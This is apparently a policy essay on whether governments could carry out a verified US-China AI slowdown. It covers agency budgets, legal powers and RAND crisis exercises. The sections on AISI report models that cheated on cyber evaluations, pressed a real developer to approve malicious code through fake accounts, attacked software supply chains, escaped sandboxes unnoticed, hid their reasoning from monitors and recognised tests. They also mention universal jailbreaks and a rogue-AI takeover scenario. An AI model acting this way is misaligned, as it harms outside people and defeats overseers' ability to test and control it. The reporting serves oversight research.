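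Stopping in 2035 would take extraordinary discipline. According to Hamamoto, the scenario has the economy growing by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. Larsen expects governments to face tens of trillions of dollars' worth of economic pressure from industry, and asks for help designing a regulator that companies could not capture. He says the team is especially uncertain about the scenario's treatment of American domestic governance because it lies further outside their expertise.

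In the scenario, AI itself supplies some of the missing competence. Alexander describes a hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will advise voters and politicians in the 2030s and make ambitious policy possible again. Even if they do, governments would have to find the chips, halt training and negotiate the rules in 2029 and 2030, before most of that help was available.

### Data centres as hostages

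Plan A slows research but lets companies keep building data centres. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, more than 200 times the total implied by the 2029 declaration threshold. If the deal then collapsed, everyone could use those chips to race.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that the plan could therefore make things worse. By his figures, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Nobody knows whether Larsen's ratio works in reverse, but if it does, a hundred times more compute would make takeoff 36 times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then be over in about ten days, too little time for any of the seven functions to do much.

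AI 2040 addresses this problem with "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the other country's military. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Both countries would lose their new compute, ideally without anyone being hurt. Kokotajlo also suggests kill switches that each country could use on the other's data centres.

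The name comes from nuclear deterrence, but the comparison is weak in at least one important way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical post whose author discussed it with the project, points out that radar can detect a missile launch. With AI, the equivalent warning might be a panel of experts who cannot agree on whether a training method is dangerous. A government could also destroy the compute for an unrelated reason. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, for example, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' supply.

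Friedman adds that valuable, exposed data centres invite a first strike, because each side might fear losing its chance to act. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than countries with interests of their own. These objections seem right, and the project has accepted part of Davidson's objection. Larsen would like a version of Plan A that mainly limits the number of chips. This would leave less compute to race with, and he thinks it would be easier to enforce.

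### The authors' odds, and the alternatives

Hamamoto reports that five of the authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A at between 3 and 15 percent. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5 to 20 percent, but for the looser target of "Plan A (or something like it)". Friedman reports that the authors' analysis gives a deal roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3 to 15 percent range, this implies a chance of between 2 and 8 percent that governments adopt the plan and keep it in good order for a decade.

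*AI 2040* compares Plan A with other courses the United States could take. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how each would turn out if the government started attempting it in early 2029, but warned that he was not at all confident in the exact numbers.

| Plan | What happens | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
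| B | America sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | America regulates its own companies, without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company gives up some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Much of Plan A's advantage comes from having more time. In Lifland's account, takeoff lasts about six years under Plan A and one year under Plan D, so safety researchers can do a million person-years of work under Plan A instead of 200.

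AI 2040 often answers critics by saying that the alternatives are worse, and its numbers allow a rough test of this. A very pessimistic assumption is that every deal that collapsed or became seriously impaired would lead to an AI takeover. If 48 percent of deals failed in this way, Plan A would still beat Plan D as long as the deals that held avoided a takeover about 48 percent of the time (0.25 divided by 0.52). To beat C+, they would have to avoid one about 87 percent of the time. So the argument against racing holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about governments. The argument for an international deal over domestic regulation is more fragile, and depends on how dangerous a failed deal would be, which is what Davidson worries about.

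*AI 2040* also discusses Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI development, and says it might be better than Plan A. Plan S is described as simpler, so well-meaning regulators without much expertise are less likely to botch it. *AI 2040* still favors Plan A, on the grounds that a halt would probably break down within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that a halt can't stop every secret project, and that the risk from them grows the longer it lasts. Both problems also apply to Plan A. The choice partly depends on whether regulators would be better at running a complicated system for eleven years or at enforcing a simple halt for longer.

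### Would each country need the other's strengths?

Friedman mainly objects that AI 2040 treats state capacity as a general ability that a frightened government can apply to any task, when China and the United States are good at different things. China is good at financing infrastructure, directing companies and mobilising industry. Plan A requires it to open its records, but it is much worse at independent audits and at honest disclosure of anything connected to its military. The United States has stronger courts, more private expertise and better allies. Plan A requires it to command its industry as China does, but it can't quickly tell companies what to do.

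Friedman lists who could obstruct the plan in the United States. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the companies' objections, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. As he puts it, "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." The plan would use independent evaluators to make up for the government's lack of expertise. Friedman accepts that the evaluators would help officials understand the technology, but they would not give officials legal authority or a way to enforce their decisions.

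AI 2040's standard reply, that Plan A is a recommendation, doesn't answer the complaint that Washington couldn't carry it out, because a recommendation is only useful to someone who can follow it. If the president signed the deal and then spent two years in court with data centre owners, the plan would fail even though the government had followed the advice.

The project has since moved closer to its critics' position. In August 2026, according to Hamamoto, it suggested that America might do better to regulate its own companies before seeking an international agreement. Its tentative options included a temporary pause, a rule that companies use about 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers, and a ban on using the newest models to automate AI research. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that cutting the share of compute used for AI research from around half to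 about 10 percent would slow the race considerably. Regulating American companies first would test whether Washington can make them comply before China's security depends on its ability to do that. It might also slow Chinese companies, which learn a lot from American models.

Friedman would also start small, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and domestic laws that could survive a change of president. His disagreement with AI 2040 is now less about the first steps than about whether they could lead to Plan A in time.

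They also disagree about why the two countries would want a deal. Friedman argues that whatever makes the plan attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, makes it unacceptable to Washington. The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept because it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this too, since America's lead in AI models is perhaps eight months and China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. The AI Futures Project conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. It added that America would then have more reason to want a deal.

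That is fair, but whichever country is ahead still needs a reason to stop. In his interview, Kokotajlo argues that an AI system might well turn on its owner, which a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to do, and that a president or chief executive could use superintelligence to end American democracy. Plan A therefore depends on American leaders fearing their own AI systems more than they fear losing their lead. If they don't, better inspections would not answer Friedman's objection.

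### Who settles a dispute?

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning new skills while people use it. This could be very profitable, but it would also undermine safety cases, because regulators examine a model before its release and this one would change afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

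*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this shows half of the agreement is missing. *AI 2040* explains in detail how countries could monitor each other and destroy each other's compute, but says almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In the scenario, countries ban whatever a majority of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce results that differ from what raw power would dictate. The critic suspects that the gap is no accident, since any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

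The project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. It also argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if countries had to handle each dispute without a set procedure. The critic answered that the lack of structure could prevent the deal altogether, because leaders would want to know the rules before trading a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that their main rival could wreck their economy.

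The critic has the stronger argument. The project's reply shows that a loose deal might be worth having, but not that anyone would sign one. If Davidson is right about what happens when a loose deal fails, it also isn't clearly better than the present situation. The two objections reinforce each other, because a larger stock of compute makes the plan depend more on a credible threat to destroy it, and this increases both countries' need for a way to avoid carrying out the threat by mistake.

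Kokotajlo gives a more promising answer in his interview, where he compares Plan A to the cooperation between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Such officials might settle most disputes before they reached a president. But the wartime allies faced an enemy that both could see, and their cooperation ended soon after they defeated it. Each government would also need hundreds of people who understood AI well enough to negotiate about it, and would have to keep them from taking jobs at companies that could pay them far more.

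The plan also depends on governments restraining themselves at home. According to the critic, the monitoring system would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, and little in the plan would force them to respect the promised privacy. The project answered that surveillance would probably be worse under Plans B, C and D. It also said that Plan A would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on new, advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those changes would be real improvements, but they don't solve the problem of enforcing the privacy promises, because each country has a strong interest in checking the other's training runs and little interest in how the other treats its own citizens.

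### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have started talking about AI much sooner than in the scenario. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit that month. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

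The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

These steps are some evidence for Plan A's premise. Two rivals that distrust each other have both decided AI is worth discussing at the highest level. Friedman claims that a shared danger doesn't guarantee a bargain, but it could still start one. An incident channel would help with noticing and responding, provided somebody on each side answers it and knows what to do. But none of the reported steps requires a company to declare a chip, admit a foreign inspector or stop a training run. They look less like the first year of Plan A than like the measures Friedman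 considers worthwhile, which include crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Alexander estimates that the monitoring devices would take one or two years to prepare, so engineers who began in early 2027 could have them ready for a deal in 2029. If they began only after the two countries signed, training would have to stay paused for a year or more while inspectors counted chips and watched cameras.

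## How much capacity do governments have now?

There are almost no inspectors for AI data centres yet, so a government preparing for such a deal would have to start with the agencies it has. In late 2026 these are few and mostly new. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, as does its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. The Cyberspace Administration of China decides which AI services companies may offer to the Chinese public.

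### Small agencies and large companies

CAISSI receives $10 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies a budget of around $80 million for AISI. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI spent the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget in about half a day and AISI's in about four days. OpenAI also employs several thousand people, whereas AISI reported having just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024.

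The comparison is a bit unfair, because a tester doesn't have to train the model. America's road safety agency crash-tests cars without building them. But testing AI is getting expensive too. AISI has found that giving an AI agent more compute during a test changes how capable it looks and how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. A tester who can't pay for long runs may underestimate what a model can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that some testers were getting far less time than in the past to study a model before its release. A bigger budget would pay for more compute, but testers would get more time only if the company agreed to it or a law required it.

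The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many were lawyers, economists or administrators, and only some worked on the most advanced models. Chinese regulators publish too little about their staff and budgets for a useful comparison.

### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and at the start of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April the Trump administration hired Collin Burns as its new director, but he was gone in less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). Chris Fall replaced him.

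In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire.

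Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was still doing both jobs in November.

In July AISI published a joint assessment with the centre. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. The centre's public reports then stopped, and by August members of Congress were asking why it no longer published its findings on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI, whose models the centre examines, had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

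CAISSI got its new name in the autumn. On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies have followed the order unevenly (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In official US usage, the term now covers ordinary chatbots, so CAISSI's name does not mean that it tests systems far more capable than people. If Obernolte's bill passed as written, the centre would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

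In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. About a week later, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

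The administration says it made the move because coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Supporters add that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's judgements, or soften its findings to please the industry.

Both sides have a point, because the move affects different functions. An evaluator who works near the president's advisers can quickly warn someone with authority, which should help with deciding. Congress, the states and the public would notice less, because they would hear only what the White House passed on. The administration's argument would be more convincing if the centre were still publishing, since better coordination doesn't require secrecy. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific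 questions about CAISSI.

The centre has kept working through all this. In October it and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On average the models got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. They usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. The government chose the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

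That work is useful but was slow. The partnership began in February 2025, so its first benchmark took about 20 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grew about 46-fold in that time. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. The turnover at CAISSI supports this, although most of the damage so far seems to be to its leadership and openness. A new director and a decision to publish could repair much of that within months.

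### How Britain built a testing institute

AISI is the best evidence that a government can learn about frontier AI quickly. The UK set it up in 2023. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, added 23 researchers in about four months, and begun testing advanced systems before their release. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the aim as building scientific capability inside government, so that officials understand these systems as they develop.

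The institute also finds weaknesses that companies' own defences leave open. In February 2026 its researchers published an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests, and it worked against the best-defended systems. Another of its teams attacks the monitors that AI companies use inside their own laboratories. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.)

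Testing can cause incidents. In a cyber evaluation, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

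AISI made the incident public in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how staff, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how they designed them. Most evaluations could resume around the start of October. That is a respectable recovery for a public body, but Britain couldn't run some of the tests it most needed for several weeks during a period of fast model releases.

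Companies have made similar mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' real systems during evaluations. The search missed a fourth, which staff found only after they had begun assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider follow-up search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases as serious.

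No public evaluator could have run that search, since the transcripts belonged to Anthropic. But having to show its records to an outsider helped the company notice something it had missed. A small agency could have the same effect without a company's resources, as long as the company had to answer the agency's questions.

### Tests that the models recognise

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a problem that more staff would not necessarily solve. Developers and evaluators often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning, or both. Monitorability is how well these monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. In a May report that drew on 25 expert interviews, AISI had predicted that monitorability would decline, as its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues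 (2026) then measured it in pre-release tests of models, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't help when the model doesn't need to write any. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

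In another experiment, researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the escape attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for every earlier model.

The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 times 0.45). AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, a government usually wants to know what a model could do if it tried, and 45 percent is the more relevant number for that question.

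In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. A model can consider this possibility without changing its behavior, but if it behaves better when it suspects a test, regulators can rely much less on a clean result.

A hypothetical example shows how much less evaluators learn from a clean test when a model can recognise tests. Suppose they start with a 20 percent suspicion that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would misbehave in half of all tests while a safe one never would. A clean test would lower their suspicion to about 11 percent. If a dangerous model recognised most tests and so misbehaved in only 5 percent of all tests, a clean test would lower their suspicion only to about 19 percent.

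This is already causing disagreement about real models. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. Training might have improved, or the newer models might be more aware of being evaluated. The two explanations have opposite implications for whether a government should let a company release its next model.

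Anthropic has better tools for studying its own models, but it hasn't settled the question either. Its researchers look for signs of test awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. They linked that awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts they audited, and in 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

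Evaluators can draw some conclusions anyway. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. That seems right, but it doesn't help a regulator, who needs to be able to rely on a passed test before approving a release.

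AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Google and OpenAI have reported similar declines in their own newest models. AISI did very well at noticing the problem, which it predicted in May and had measured by December. But its ability to understand the models is now weakening, despite its money and good staff.

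### What can governments order?

Even a trustworthy test result would help only if someone could act on it. Powers over AI companies vary a lot between jurisdictions.

| Power | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand information** | Mostly voluntary; some state laws bind | Voluntary | Binding | Binding for public services |
| **Test a model** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding in some circumstances | Binding before public launch |
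| **Block or withdraw a release** | No general power | No general power | Binding | Binding |
| **Shut down or seize compute** | General emergency and defence laws | General emergency law | None in the AI Act | Broad state powers |

On paper, the EU has the strongest powers of any democratic government. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

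These powers depend heavily on the model reaching the European market. The AI Act exempts research and development before that point, so a company that kept its best model for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, might largely avoid them. A company could also release a model everywhere except Europe.

China's rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion, and let officials suspend a service that breaks the rules. They don't apply to systems that a company never offers to the public. A 2024 technical standard from Chinese regulators lists 31 risks for developers to test for. Most concern political content, discrimination, or commercial and personal rights, and none concerns a model escaping control. Chinese officials added loss of control to a later, nonbinding framework.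 Chinese regulators have far more practice than Western ones at delaying launches, mostly because of concerns about what a chatbot might say.

California has one of the few binding rules about AI models that companies haven't released. A state law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents within 15 days, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These requirements help California notice a problem, but the law doesn't let the office stop a model's development.

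The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. In September, leaders of the main companies, including Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, met Trump at the White House, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes the resulting pact as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not said how it would check that they were doing it. CAISSI has a role in the administration's system for testing models before deployment, but it can't compel companies to participate.

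AISI has no such power either, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Instead, AISI offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort to agree on good practice. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a company might be less willing to let an agency test a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did with Mythos 5, if the agency could punish it for the results. But a company can stop cooperating, and it has most reason to do so when a test might delay a valuable release, which is also when a government most needs access. Congress and several other legislatures are considering bills to change this.

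Stopping a dangerous system that is already running could require a government to shut down data centres. American officials would have to rely on general defence and emergency laws, which Congress did not write with AI in mind. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A court might well be more sympathetic if an AI system were spreading between data centres, but officials with hours to act would not know that beforehand. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act allows ministers to make emergency regulations, including to requisition property, but no government has ever made such regulations.

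### Counting chips

Export controls are the main exception to the US government's reliance on promises. Companies need a licence to send the most advanced chips to many countries, and people who smuggle them can go to prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these rules, had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff in 2024 to police exports of everything from machine tools to chemicals. That is 19 times CAISI's budget, but very little of it goes to watching AI chips abroad. Grunewald and Fist found in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that the bureau had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

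The bureau's experience is the closest the United States has come to testing the chip accounting in *AI 2040*. Its powers cover chips that leave the country, so it has no general authority to inspect what an American company runs on chips at home. It also has trouble finding chips abroad. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those chips were about as powerful as an H100, the median is 50 times the stock that *AI 2040* expects each owner to account for within a year.

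A treaty would make the job easier because both governments would help inspectors, instead of one of them ignoring the smuggling. *AI 2040* also allows for amnesties and rewards, which the bureau could adopt now. But the high end of the estimate for one year of smuggling into one country is more than ten times the low end, and under Plan A each government would have to be confident that its count of the other's hidden chips was off by no more than about 1 percent of the world's compute.

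## What happened when officials rehearsed an AI crisis?

An agency's budget and legal powers don't show how officials would use them under pressure, so several organisations have tried to find out with tabletop exercises. In these facilitated discussions, participants play officials facing an invented crisis. Governments ran similar exercises for pandemics before 2020.

RAND runs a series of crisis exercises called Day After AGI. Each session simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and usually ten to 16 participants play the committee's members. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options prepared by their imaginary staff and agree on what to recommend to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the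 worse, and they do it again. A session takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

### An attack nobody can explain

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a first turn in which a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers have hijacked driverless cars, drones, robots, and the computers that run water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, the agencies have established that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through networks worldwide and started taking over factories.

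| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked for the US government, and 11 of those 17 played together in the last run. Analysts made up 33 of the 39 players in the other three runs. The results are therefore better evidence of how security analysts think than of how officials do. The findings that Smith and colleagues report from all four runs deserve the most weight, because the group made up entirely of officials reached them too.

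In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely on cybersecurity.

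If China were not behind the attack, mobilising against it would destroy the cooperation needed to contain the AI. If China were responsible, working closely with it might give the attacker useful information. Waiting for proof would also be risky, because the agents in the scenario had spread around the world by the time anyone identified them.

The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures would buy some time, but they wouldn't contain agents running on foreign machines.

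Players in all four runs also wanted a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. The incident channel that Washington announced after the September 2026 summit might become one. Its hardest test would come in a crisis like the first turn of Robot Insurgency, when Chinese officials would have to persuade already suspicious Americans that China was not responsible.

### What could they switch off?

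The players wanted to shut down the hijacked machines, but in every run they doubted that the United States could do so on a large scale. They then asked whether it could switch off only the most dangerous ones, and weren't sure about that either. Officials would have to know which machines were in use, which were vulnerable, and which companies could turn them off. The players had no such list, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. An official might learn from that list that water supplies matter, but not which pumping station to disconnect first.

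Many of the machines come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Some players pointed out that a hijacked machine might ignore an order sent over the network, and suggested building in physical switches. In the two runs where players considered what the government could have done beforehand, they worried about security and civil rights. A government that could remotely disable millions of private machines could abuse that power, and a hacker might steal it.

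Once they knew an AI was responsible, players in every run wanted to attack it, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate an attack. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the emergency might justify it, while others feared people would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery.

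These doubts bear on a bill that would require a kill switch on advanced AI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that the bill has support from both American parties and some of the industry, although experts question whether anyone could turn off every AI system. A switch would be most useful while a model was running only in its developer's data centres. In Robot Insurgency, the AI was already on machines all over the world, and their owners might not know it was there.

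### AGI claims and an escaped virus

RAND has used the same format for other crises and published the results under the same main title, *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran one of these exercises, Two Moonshots, six times. In it, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a test that it considers proof of AGI and asks the government for direct support.

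The players needed to know whether either claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself, since the company was using its evidence of having built AGI to argue for help. They also disagreed about how to respond. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. In *AI 2027*, two committee members decide between racing and slowing down. Two Moonshots suggests that such a split is quite realistic, because people who hear the same briefing can give opposite advice if they already hold different views about what AGI would do.

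Viral Uplift was the biggest of these exercises, with ten runs and 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's scenario, in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally or just makes existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which would be useful either way.

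The series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher who worked on Viral Uplift, describes the series as a source of structured feedback for a field that is still largely speculative. RAND eventually wants to identify capabilities that would help in several kinds of crisis, and better information is an obvious candidate. The players wanted to know who had launched an attack in Robot Insurgency, whether a machine was really AGI in Two Moonshots, and whether a new disease was spreading in Viral Uplift. In terms of the seven functions, the players were struggling to notice and understand before they had to compel anyone.

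### Three European cabinets

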